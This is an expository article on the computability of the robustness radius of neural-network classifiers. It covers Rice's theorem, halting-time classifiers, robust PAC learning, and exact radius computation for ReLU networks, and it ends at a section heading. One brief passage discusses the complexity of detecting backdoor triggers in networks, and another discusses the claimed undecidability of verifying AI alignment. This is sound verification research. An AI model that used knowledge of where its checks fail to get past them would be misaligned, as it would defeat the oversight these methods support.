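# Whether the robustness radius of a learned classifier can be computed: Rice's theorem and the decidable cases of neural-network verification

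## What the robustness radius is, and four questions one can ask about it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as assigning an image of a handwritten digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most learned classifiers compute a numerical score for each class and pick the class with the highest score. A small change to the input can change which class is picked, and for many trained networks this change can be too small for a person to see. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that makes the classifier pick a different class.

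The robustness radius matters wherever a wrong label has serious consequences. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) studies a program that uses measurements of speed and friction to detect failing reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Two small neural networks make part of the diagnosis, and the team wanted a proof that slightly perturbed measurements would not change the result.

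Rice's theorem, a general result about what algorithms can determine about programs, rules out an algorithm that computes the radius for arbitrary programs, but one exists for many neural networks. Which cases are computable depends on exactly how the radius is defined and what counts as computing it.

### Networks, scores and margins

A feedforward network computes its scores in layers. Each layer maps a vector x to σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and σ is an activation function applied to every coordinate. The ReLU activation is max(0, z), whose graph has two straight pieces. The sigmoid activation is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Three ReLU units suffice to compute the larger of two numbers, since max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) (Bollig 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). Many classifiers end with a softmax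 layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the label.

Fix an input x0 and let c be the class that the classifier gives it. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j at x. The margin is

g(x) = f_c(x) − max { f_j(x) : j ≠ c }.

The class c stays fixed while x varies, and g(x) is positive where c still has the highest score and negative where another class scores higher. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds a layer to the network that outputs the difference between the score of c and each score, so a verifier only has to check signs. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) treats verification as an optimisation problem, in which the network is robust against a given rival class when the smallest score difference over all permitted inputs is positive.

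### Norms and the radius

The size of a change depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ball of radius ε around x0 contains every input within distance ε of x0. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, in which each coordinate varies independently within its own interval.

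*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm as part of the robustness specification, and a linear classifier shows why. If the label is the sign of w·x + b, the radius at x0 is |w·x0 + b| divided by the ℓ1 norm of w when one measures changes in ℓ∞, by the ℓ2 norm when one measures them in ℓ2, and by the ℓ∞ norm when one measures them in ℓ1. If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x0 = (1, 1), then w·x0 = 7, and the radius is 7/7 = 1 in ℓ∞, 7/5 = 1.4 in ℓ2 and 7/4 = 1.75 in ℓ1.

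For a general classifier the definition, in the form that Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, use, comes to

r(x0) = inf { ‖x − x0‖ : the classifier gives x a class other than c }.

The definition uses an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because there may be no nearest point with a different label. In the linear example, suppose the classifier counts a value of exactly zero as positive. Points on the dividing line then keep the original label. Points just beyond it have the other label, and their distances get arbitrarily close to 1.4 without reaching it. If the classifier gives every input the same label, the radius is infinite.

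### Ties

At a tie, g(x) = 0 and two or more classes share the highest score. Software has to choose one of them, and Bollig's definition picks the lowest-numbered class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, look for the nearest tie, and *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) measures the distance to the surface on which two classes tie. The distance to the nearest tie usually equals the distance to the nearest change of label, because the margin becomes negative just past the tie.

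The margin can also fall to zero and rise again without becoming negative. For example, with a single input variable and x0 = 0, a small ReLU network can compute the margin g(x) = min(|x − 1|, 3 − x). This margin is 1 at x0, falls to zero at x = 1, rises again, and becomes negative only beyond x = 3. The strict radius, which is the distance to points with negative margin, is therefore 3. The tie-inclusive radius, which is the distance to points with negative or zero margin, is 1. However the software breaks ties, the robustness radius is at least the tie-inclusive radius and at most the strict radius.

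Yousefzadeh and O'Leary mention the case in a footnote and consider it extremely unlikely. That is reasonable for a trained network, but an algorithm that must be correct for every network in a class cannot rely on it. Several of the difficulties in this subject occur exactly at ties.

Working tools also need a rule for ties. VNN-LIB is the common language for verification queries, and an example query in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) contains the condition Y0 ≤ Y1. A tie satisfies this condition, so queries of that form concern the tie-inclusive radius. Small numerical tolerances change the question again. Earlier editions of the field's annual competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only up to a fixed tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another produced a counterexample to it, and both answers counted as correct (Ladner, Kaulen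 and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses the condition by at most 0.0001 still earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

### Robustness as reachability

A local robustness query is the question of whether every point within distance ε of x0 gets the same label, c, as x0. It is easier to work with the negation, which is whether some input in that ball produces an output in a forbidden region, the set of score vectors in which at least one other class scores at least as high as c. For ten digits, this set is the union of nine regions, each defined by one linear inequality, so one can check each region separately or combine all nine in a single query with an "or".

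Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the general form of this problem, called REACH. Given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, REACH asks whether some input that satisfies the input constraints produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. For robustness, the output constraints describe the outputs that the classifier must not produce. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that ℓ∞ robustness queries can be translated into questions of this kind in linear time. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so it needs only the inequalities −ε ≤ x_i − x0_i ≤ ε for each coordinate. The ℓ1 ball can also be described linearly by adding a helper variable for the size of each coordinate's change and requiring the helpers to sum to at most ε. The ℓ2 ball involves squares, so it falls outside this linear framework.

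A verifier is a program that tries to answer such queries. In the competition, it receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and reports that the property holds, that a counterexample violates it, or that the outcome is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict and complete if it always reaches one. Neither quality is very useful alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "robust" is complete. The competition's scoring strongly favors soundness over completeness, awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for an error.

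Definitions of a complete verifier vary somewhat. *FAME* (2026) calls a verifier complete if it can certify every true property, whereas *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) requires it to produce a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust. A sound verifier that always reaches a verdict recognises both robust and non-robust cases.

### Four tasks

"Computing the radius" can mean any of the following:

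- Decision: given a rational number ε, determine whether the radius exceeds ε.
- Exact output: write down the radius itself in some finite form.
- Approximation: given a rational δ > 0, output a number within δ of the radius.
- Certification: output some positive number that the radius provably does not fall below.

The decision task is close to the local robustness query, but their answers can differ when the radius equals the threshold ε. If the scores are continuous, the closed ball of radius ε contains no ties or negative margins exactly when the tie-inclusive radius is greater than ε, and it contains no negative margins exactly when the strict radius is at least ε.

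Exact output is the most demanding task. The ℓ2 radius can be irrational even for a linear classifier. For example, it is 1/√2 when w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x0 = (1, 0). The finite form may therefore have to be something like a polynomial and an interval containing exactly one of its roots. From this description, one can compare the radius with any rational number and compute it to any number of digits, which solves the decision and approximation tasks.

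An algorithm for the decision question can also approximate the radius by bisection. Bisection starts with an interval that contains the radius, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that can still contain the radius, and repeats. If the radius lies between 0 and 1, ten queries narrow it to within 0.001. The method needs an initial upper bound, which a bounded input space provides once a query has confirmed that the label changes somewhere in it. Each query can take a long time. Elsaleh and colleagues ran this procedure to a precision of 0.001 on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using a fully connected network. A standard verifier finished 160 of them within the time limit, and a version that reused findings from earlier queries finished 185.

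In general, bisection gives the radius only to a chosen precision, because the interval keeps shrinking but never reaches length zero. The statement in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) that a binary search on the yes/no question gives the size of the minimal perturbation needs this qualification. *QVIP* (2022) states explicitly that binary search finds the maximum radius only if the candidate radii are fixed-point values, of which a bounded range contains finitely many. Bisection can also determine the exact value if the radius is known to be a fraction with denominator at most N, because an interval shorter than 1/N² then contains only one candidate.

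Being able to approximate the radius does not in turn let us decide how it compares with ε. If the radius differs from ε, a precise enough approximation will show which side of ε it lies on. But if the two are equal, no approximation can rule out either side, and the algorithm runs forever. For some classes of network, the problem is unsolvable only because of this case.

Certification is the least demanding of the four problems, because it requires only a positive lower bound on the radius. If the radius is positive, an approximation algorithm can refine its estimate until the lower end of the interval is above zero, and that lower end is a certificate. A certification method doesn't necessarily approximate the radius, since 0.1 is a valid certificate even when the radius is 1.4. Brau and colleagues point out that the true distance to the decision boundary is the largest possible certificate.

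Published evaluations mostly report results for the decision question at a few values of ε, and the results can depend heavily on which values are used. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The average share of test inputs that a verifier could certify within five minutes fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008. A table of radii would be more informative than either figure.

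### One algorithm for a whole family

A family of yes/no questions is decidable if one algorithm always halts with the right answer to every question in the family. A single yes/no question always has such an algorithm, even if nobody knows which one it is, as Poonen (2012) remarks in *Undecidable problems*. For one fixed network, input and ε, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, so it makes no sense to call the network's robustness at that input and ε undecidable. The same holds for any finite list of networks, each with a fixed input and ε, since a program can store the answers in a table.

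If the network and input are fixed and only ε varies, some program correctly answers "does the radius exceed ε?" for all rational ε exactly when the radius is infinite or a computable real number, meaning one that an algorithm can approximate to any requested precision. The program may depend on facts about that network that nobody has discovered. The more useful question is whether a single algorithm can answer correctly for every network in a class, given the network's description, x0 and ε. The description must be a finite string, so the theorems usually assume rational weights.

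Some families are semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm always halts when the answer is "yes" but may run forever when it is "no". The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Running the program and waiting confirms every "yes", but Turing proved that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. A family is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable, since one can run the two searches side by side until one succeeds. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) uses this condition as its definition of decidability.

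The search for adversarial inputs is one-sided in this way. Suppose the scores are continuous and an algorithm can approximate them at rational points. If some point in a ball of positive radius has a negative margin, then so does a rational point in the ball, and a systematic search will eventually find one. But failing to find one after any finite number of samples doesn't prove robustness, because those samples can't cover every point in the ball. Confirming robustness requires knowing how the network behaves between the samples.

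### The cost of an answer

A decidable problem can still take far too much time or memory to solve. Complexity classes group decidable problems by how these needs grow with the length of the input, which here is the description of the network and the query in bits.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length. Linear programming is in P, and it includes finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

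A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange prove that REACH is one of them for piecewise linear networks with rational weights.

coNP is the mirror image of NP: every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. Robustness queries for the same networks belong here in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, since evidence of a single counterexample establishes the "no".

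PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, because an algorithm can try all short proofs one after another, reusing the same memory.

NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The hardest of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

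### What can vary

Four factors determine whether an algorithm exists for a class of networks, and at what cost.

The activation function determines what kind of equations describe the network. ReLU leads to linear inequalities, while the sigmoid introduces the exponential function. Wurm notes that a network's output may then be neither rational nor algebraic, and that even finding the larger of two scores at a single input can be a problem.

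The number system matters because the theorems usually concern real numbers, while computers use finitely many bits. Roy and colleagues describe solvers that treat a network as real-valued even though it runs in floating-point arithmetic. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB lets users specify in a query whether they mean real or floating-point arithmetic.

A feedforward network runs each layer once, so the length of its computation is fixed. A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly to a sequence of inputs, with no limit set in advance on the number of steps.

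Finally, one can ask how exact the answer must be. The algorithm may have to handle a radius exactly equal to ε, or it may be allowed to return an approximation or a lower bound.

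## Rice's theorem applied to classifiers

A trained network is a program, even though no programmer wrote it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) takes this view and treats robustness as a formal specification, which is a precise condition on a program's inputs and outputs. Whether an algorithm can compute the robustness radius is then a special case of the older question of what an algorithm can determine about a program's behavior from its code.

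### The theorem and its proof

A program that takes a natural number as input may either output a natural number or run forever. It computes a partial function, which is undefined at the inputs where the program runs forever. We can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, for example by length and then alphabetically, and write φ_e for the partial function that program e computes. These functions are the partial computable functions. Each has infinitely many programs, since adding instructions that do nothing changes the program but not the function.

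A property of programs is a set P of program numbers. The property is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, meaning that whenever φ_m = φ_n, P contains both m and n or neither. "Outputs 0 on input 5" is extensional, but "has fewer than 1,000 instructions" is not. A property is nontrivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

Rice's theorem: every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable.

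The proof turns a decision algorithm for any such property into one for the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D decides a nontrivial extensional property P, and consider a program that never halts on any input. We can assume that this program lacks P, since otherwise we can swap D's "yes" and "no" and argue about the negation of P. Because P is nontrivial, some program b has it. Now take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t that does the following on input x:

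1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Run b on x and output the result.

Writing t only requires copying text, so it takes finite time even if a would run forever. If a halts on i, then t computes the same function as b, so t has P. If a does not halt on i, then t never gets past its first step on any input, so it computes the same function as the program that never halts, and t lacks P. We could therefore determine whether a halts on i by running D on t. No algorithm can do this for every a and i, so D cannot exist.

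Rice's original version, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), concerns sets instead of functions. Each program represents the set of values it outputs. Rice showed that every nontrivial semi-decidable property of these sets holds for the set of all natural numbers. If a nontrivial property were decidable, it and its negation would both be semi-decidable, so both would hold for that set, which is impossible. Rice also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions.

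### The radius of an arbitrary program

To apply the theorem, let programs take vectors of rational numbers, coded as natural numbers, and output class labels. Fix an input x0 and a rational number ε ≥ 0. The property is that the program halts on x0 and its radius there exceeds ε. If the program never halts on some other input, that input has no label, and we can leave it out when defining the radius. Counting it as a change of label would lead to the same conclusion.

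Whether the radius at x0 exceeds ε is an extensional property of a program, because the radius depends only on the label each input gets. The property is also nontrivial, because a program that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius, while a program that outputs 1 when the input's first coordinate is greater than x0's, and 0 otherwise, has radius 0 at x0. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides this property for arbitrary programs, even with x0 and ε fixed in advance.

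A reasonable objection to this proof is that it relies on classifiers that may run forever. If b is the program that always outputs class 0, then t has an infinite radius when a halts and never outputs a label when a does not. An algorithm that decides the radius would only have to detect whether t ever outputs anything. Nobody wants to deploy such a classifier, and a feedforward network always finishes after a known number of operations. A result about programs that always halt needs a different proof.

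### Classifiers that always halt

Let M be a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, with an idle first step added so that it cannot halt before step 2. The halting-time classifier for M takes a rational number and writes it as p/q in lowest terms, with q positive. It simulates M for q steps and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The classifier always halts because it simulates at most q steps.

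The input 0 is the fraction 0/1, so it gets label 0. Suppose M halts at step 1,000. Then 1/999 gets label 0, but 1/1000, 1/1001 and so on get label 1. These fractions come arbitrarily close to 0, so the radius at 0 is 0. If M never halts, every input gets label 0 and the radius is infinite. An algorithm that could distinguish a zero radius from an infinite one, even just for these classifiers, would solve the halting problem.

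Therefore no algorithm can approximate the radius either, however large an error we allow. A certification method can avoid mistakes by never returning a bound. But a method that found a positive lower bound whenever the radius was positive would confirm every case in which M never halts, which no algorithm can do. Testing fractions one after another still finds any counterexample, so "the radius is less than ε" is semi-decidable for classifiers that always halt, while "the radius is at least ε" is not.

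The radius is still uncomputable if we require the classifier to run in polynomial time. Simulating M for q steps takes exponential time in the number of digits of q, but we can change the classifier to simulate M for only as many steps as q has binary digits, which takes polynomial time. Fractions close to 0 can have denominators with arbitrarily many digits, so the radius at 0 is still 0 if M halts and infinite if it does not.

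These classifiers depend on the denominator of the input, which can differ greatly between nearby fractions. An ordinary network has continuous scores, so a positive margin at x0 stays positive in some ball around x0, and the radius there is greater than 0. Continuity rules out this example, but it does not by itself make the radius computable.

Rice's 1953 paper extends the theorem to sets listed by functions that always halt, and even to sets listed by primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Local robustness is a property of such a set. If we list the rational points of a ball, starting with x0, the classifier maps them to a list of labels, and it is robust on the ball exactly when the set of labels has one member.

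Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, points out that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions. The property f(0) = 0 is extensional and nontrivial, but one can decide it by running the program on 0. Similarly, one can always find the label that a halting classifier gives to x0 by running it. Questions about infinitely many inputs, such as whether f has a zero or is constant, remain undecidable because, as with the halting-time classifier, a primitive recursive function can check whether a machine halts within t steps.

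### What the code reveals

In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) works out exactly which properties are decidable for programs that always halt. The result applies to any class of always-halting functions whose programs an algorithm can list, such as the primitive recursive functions or the functions computable in polynomial time.

All the decidable properties are combinations of two basic kinds, as *The decidable properties of subrecursive functions* also explains. The simpler kind specifies the function's values on finitely many inputs, so one can check it by running the program on those inputs. The other kind concerns how compressible the function's outputs are. The complexity of a finite list of values is the smallest i for which the outputs of f_i begin with that list. For each computable, nondecreasing, unbounded function h, f has the corresponding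 property if, for every n, its first n outputs have complexity at most h(n).

This condition involves infinitely many values of n, but it is decidable given the program's number. If the program has number i, then no initial part of its output has complexity above i. The condition can therefore fail only where h(n) is less than i, so there are finitely many cases to check. For all the usual classes, an algorithm that could only query the function, without seeing its code or number, could not decide the condition.

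Hoyrup proves that a property is semi-decidable exactly when it is a union of tests that some algorithm can list. Each test combines a fixed initial list of outputs with a compression condition. This result explains why robustness is not semi-decidable. Suppose the inputs are the fractions between −1 and 1, listed by increasing denominator, and consider any test that the constant classifier with label 0 passes. No computable function of a machine's description bounds how long the machine can run before halting. Some machine M therefore halts so late that its classifier first outputs 1 only after the test's initial list has ended and h has grown past the classifier's number. Until then the classifier's outputs match those of the constant classifier, and afterwards their complexity is within the limit. The classifier therefore passes the test even though its radius at 0 is 0, so every test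 that accepts the constant classifier also accepts some classifier that is not robust.

The code adds little to what one can learn by querying the program. Hoyrup shows that whatever one can semi-decide from the code of a program in such a class, one can also semi-decide by querying it, given an upper bound on the program's number. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem of 1956, the bound is unnecessary for arbitrary programs, which may run forever.

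### Robust loss in learning theory

A learning algorithm that tries to minimize errors under perturbation faces a similar problem, because it may have to count those errors. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies when such learning is possible for algorithms with no limit on running time. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner given enough examples must with high probability find a predictor almost as good as the best one in a given class.

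In this setting, the inputs are natural numbers, or objects coded as natural numbers. Each input x has a perturbation set U(x), which contains the inputs that an adversary can substitute for x, and an algorithm can check whether any z belongs to U(x). The robust loss of a predictor on an example (x, y) is 1 if the predictor gives some z in U(x) a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary loss depends only on the label the predictor gives x, so one can compute it by running the predictor once. Computing the robust loss may require searching all of U(x), which can be infinite.

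One of their constructions builds the halting problem into the perturbation sets. The set U(2i) contains 2i, along with every odd number 2j + 1 for which the i-th Turing machine, run on input i, halts within j steps. The predictor for i labels 2i with 1 and every other number with 0. Its robust loss on the example (2i, 1) is 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it does not. No algorithm can compute this loss for every i, even though each predictor only checks whether its input equals 2i.

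Unlike the halting-time classifier, this example has a simple labeling and complicated perturbation sets. This limits what it implies about image classifiers, whose perturbation sets are usually norm balls. On the natural numbers with the usual distance, a ball of finite radius contains finitely many points, so the robust loss of a computable predictor is computable.

Gourdeau and colleagues show that robust learning does not require a computable robust loss. Their example uses pairs (i, j), arranged in rows by i. An adversary can change (i, 0) into (i, j) if the j-th proof in some list proves the i-th formula of first-order logic, and can change any other (i, j) only into (i, 0). Each predictor assigns the label 1 to all pairs in the rows before some row a and to the pairs in row a up to some position b. Its robust loss on (a, 0) with label 1 depends on whether formula a has a proof later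 in the list than position b, which is undecidable in general. However, some predictors in the class give all pairs in the same row the same label. Perturbations never leave a row, so the robust loss of these predictors equals their ordinary loss. On any data, one of them is at least as good as every other predictor in the class. A learner can therefore consider only these predictors and never has to compute the robust losses of the others.

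A computable robust loss is not sufficient either. In another construction, each predictor labels the entries of a single row i up to position j with 1 and everything else with 0. An adversary can change (i, 0) into (i, k) if the i-th machine is still running after k steps. A predictor's loss on (i, 0) with label 1 can be computed by simulating the machine for j + 1 steps and checking whether it is still running. But some predictor in the class has zero loss on this example only if the machine eventually halts. So no algorithm can always determine the lowest loss in the class, even though the loss of any given predictor is computable.

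This failure occurs when the learner has no guarantee that any predictor in the class fits the data. If some predictor is guaranteed to have zero robust loss on the data, the learner can try predictors one at a time until it finds one that does. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a computable robust loss is then sufficient, provided that an algorithm can list the class's predictors and the class satisfies two standard limits on its complexity.

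### A version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network can run for an unlimited number of steps, so Rice's theorem might apply to it directly. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves that every nontrivial extensional property of its model of recurrent networks is undecidable.

Their proof relies on a general condition for extending Rice's theorem to other models of computation. Suppose the machines of a model have numbers, and machine e computes the partial function α_e. This numbering is acceptable if two computable translations exist:

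- f turns machines into ordinary programs, so that α_e = φ_f(e).
- g turns ordinary programs into machines, so that φ_e = α_g(e).

Rice's theorem holds for every acceptable numbering. If an algorithm could decide an extensional property of the machines, we could decide the corresponding property of ordinary programs by translating each program with g and running that algorithm on the result. The translation f ensures that the property of programs is nontrivial whenever the property of machines is.

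Dantsin and Wolpert define an "RNN machine" with an unlimited number of registers, each holding a natural number. A rational number takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. The machine has seven instructions. Three are neural: adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a matrix, and applying ReLU to a vector. The other four halt the machine, set a register to zero, add one to a register, and subtract one from a register. The last two can also jump to another part of the program.

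These last four are the instructions of the abacus machine, a simple register machine that can compute every partial computable function. To build the translation g, Dantsin and Wolpert convert the input vectors to a natural number, run the ordinary program using the abacus instructions, and convert the result back to vectors. This uses none of the three neural instructions, so if we deleted them, the theorem would still be true and g would work in the same way.

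The theorem is correct for the machine the paper defines, but it does not show that neural operations can simulate arbitrary programs. A typical recurrent network has a fixed number of units, applies the same weights at every step, and has no jump instructions. Proving that such a network can simulate any program requires a separate construction, and Turing-complete networks built from ReLU units exist.

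Their main example of an extensional property is robustness, which they define as continuity at every input on which the machine halts. For a classifier with discrete labels, this means having a positive radius at every such input. The radii can still be very small. For example, suppose a classifier on the rational numbers labels x by whether x² is less than 2. Its boundary points, √2 and −√2, are irrational, so every rational input has a positive radius, but the radius at 1.414 is only about 0.0002. The theorem also covers whether the radius at x0 exceeds ε, since it applies to every nontrivial extensional property.

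### Restricted classes of programs

Feedforward networks with rational weights and ReLU units satisfy only half of the condition for an acceptable numbering. One can translate any such network into an ordinary program that evaluates it, but not every program into such a network, because the networks always halt after a fixed number of operations and some programs run forever. The proof of Rice's theorem therefore fails where it constructs the program t. No network in the class can do what t must do, which is run an arbitrary program a for as long as a takes.

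Rice's theorem does not settle whether properties of these networks are decidable, because the networks cannot express every program. Each such class needs its own proof. Classifiers that always halt cannot express every program either, yet the halting-time example shows that their radius is undecidable. Three kinds of restriction are known to make questions about programs decidable, and each has a counterpart among neural networks.

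One can restrict attention to programs without loops whose operations belong to a decidable arithmetic. Such a program performs a fixed list of operations, so a single formula can express the relation between its inputs and outputs. An algorithm that decides all statements in that arithmetic therefore also decides questions about the program.

Feedforward ReLU networks fall into this group. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that a piecewise linear network with rational weights is equivalent to a formula of linear equations and inequalities whose length is proportional to the size of the network. A ReLU unit with input z and output y becomes "(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z)". A robustness query adds "for every x in the ball" in front of the formula.

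The difficulty of verification depends on how many times "for every" and "there exists" alternate in the formula. Robustness needs only "for every", so checking it is in coNP. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether there exists a trigger that works for every input. Wurm proves that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, this problem is complete for the next level of complexity above NP and coNP. If the weights can vary as well as the inputs, the formula contains products of unknowns. Verification can then be as hard as deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution, which is still decidable.

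Even when a classifier has no loops, whether its radius can be computed depends on the arithmetic it uses. Take a classifier on vectors of integers that outputs 1 where a given polynomial with integer coefficients equals zero, and 0 elsewhere. At an input with label 0, the radius is infinite exactly when the polynomial has no integer solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm decides this for all polynomials. Alfred Tarski showed that the corresponding question over the real numbers is decidable. Networks with sigmoid units also have no loops, but their formulas use the exponential function, and nobody knows whether real arithmetic with that function is decidable.

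The behavior of finite-state programs is decidable for a simpler reason. A program with k bits of memory has at most 2^k states, so if it receives no further input, it either halts or repeats a state within 2^k steps. If it repeats a state, it will loop forever, so simulating it for 2^k steps is enough to decide whether it halts. If the program reads a sequence of inputs of any length, with finitely many possibilities at each step, a search of the graph of its states finds every output it can produce.

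The neural counterparts are networks that run in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic with a set number of bits, including recurrent networks whose memory does not grow with the input. Feedforward networks of this kind also have only finitely many inputs. Matos notes that whether a function has a zero becomes decidable under that restriction. Similarly, if numerators and denominators have at most 32 bits, one can find the halting-time classifier's radius by running it on every fraction.

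These arguments prove decidability but do not give a practical method. An image of a handwritten digit in a common format has 784 pixels. If each pixel can go up or down by one gray level or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. A recurrent network with 100 memory units of 16 bits each can have as many as 2^1600 states.

Finally, some questions concern a program's text instead of its behavior. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems and gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is decidable by counting them. The paper also concludes that every nontrivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AI system is undecidable. Rice's theorem supports that conclusion for a family of systems that can express every program, but not for a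 single fixed system or for feedforward networks of the kind described above.

Some questions outside the scope of Rice's theorem are also undecidable. Dantsin and Wolpert give the example of running in polynomial time, which is not an extensional property because a fast and a slow program can compute the same function. This property is undecidable, but proving this requires a different argument.

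For a neural network, questions about the text include how many layers it has, which activation functions it uses and how large its weights are. These questions are decidable for any network, including a Turing-complete one, and some of the answers also constrain the radius. In a feedforward ReLU network, let L be the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. Moving the input a distance d changes each score by at most Ld, and so changes the gap between two scores by at most 2Ld. If L is positive and the margin at x0 is m, the ℓ2 radius is therefore at least m/(2L). This bound depends on how the network is written, because adding hidden units whose effects cancel out leaves the radius unchanged but can make L much larger and the bound much weaker.

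## ReLU networks with rational weights: computing the radius exactly

Robustness queries for a ReLU network with rational weights are decidable because they translate into linear real arithmetic, the theory of the real numbers with addition, order and multiplication by rational constants. Treating the network's linear pieces one at a time also gives the exact radius, not just a yes-or-no answer.

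### Deciding linear real arithmetic

A robustness query is violated if, at some input within ε of x0, a rival class scores at least as high as c. The formula for this condition has extra variables for each unit's weighted sum and output. Linear arithmetic allows strict as well as weak inequalities, so replacing "at least as high as" with "higher than" gives a version of the query in which ties don't count as violations.

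Bollig proves that the theory is decidable by turning formulas into automata. A real number is written as an infinite string of binary digits with a sign and a point, and several numbers are written as parallel strings with their points aligned. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite string and accepts it if the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often. One automaton checks digits and carries column by column, and accepts exactly the triples of strings in which the third number is the sum of the other two. Others check that one number is at most another, or is a fixed rational multiple of another. The constructions must allow for numbers with two binary forms, such as 6.5, which is both 110.1000… and 110.0111….

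The logical operations "and", "or" and "not" then become intersection, union and complement of automata, and "there exists x" becomes erasing the string for x. Once no variables are left, the statement is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some string, which a search of its states can determine. The method works for any combination of "for every" and "there exists", but each complement can make the automaton exponentially larger. It also does not apply to the ℓ2 ball, because no finite set of linear inequalities describes that ball.

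### One activation pattern at a time

A more direct method covers all three norms. It starts by fixing an activation pattern, which specifies which ReLU units are on and which are off. An "on" unit outputs its weighted sum and an "off" unit outputs 0, so every sum in the network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs with this pattern are those that make each "on" sum at least 0 and each "off" sum at most 0. An input that makes some sum exactly 0 belongs to more than one pattern, but this causes no error because the unit outputs 0 either way.

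Now choose a rival class j and add the inequality f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x), which is also linear within the pattern. All these inequalities together define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Finding the point of this region nearest to x0 is a standard optimization problem:

- In ℓ∞, minimize t subject to −t ≤ x_i − x0_i ≤ t for every coordinate i.
- In ℓ1, minimize t_1 + … + t_n subject to −t_i ≤ x_i − x0_i ≤ t_i for every i.
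- In ℓ2, minimize the sum of the squares (x_i − x0_i)².

The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 problems are linear programs and the ℓ2 problem is a convex quadratic program, all solvable in polynomial time. A network with N ReLU units has 2^N patterns. Solving the problem for every pattern and rival class and taking the smallest answer gives the tie-inclusive radius, which is infinite if every region is empty.

For the strict radius, the added inequality is f_j(x) > f_c(x). The region may then have no nearest point, because the closest candidates can lie on the boundary that the strict inequality excludes. We first check whether the region contains any point by solving one more linear program, which maximizes s subject to s ≤ 1, f_j(x) − f_c(x) ≥ s and the inequalities of the pattern. If the maximum is not positive, the region is empty and we discard it. Otherwise, the region contains some point y. Let z be the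 nearest point to x0 under the weak inequality. Every point on the segment from z to y, except possibly z, satisfies the strict inequality, and these points come arbitrarily close to z. The distance from x0 to z is therefore the greatest lower bound we want.

For the earlier margin min(|x − 1|, 3 − x), the strict computation returns 3 instead of 1 because it discards the two linear pieces that meet at x = 1, which never go below zero. If the software breaks ties in favor of the lowest-numbered class, using the weak inequality for rivals numbered below c and the strict one for rivals numbered above c also gives the radius of the classifier exactly as defined.

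### What kind of number the radius is

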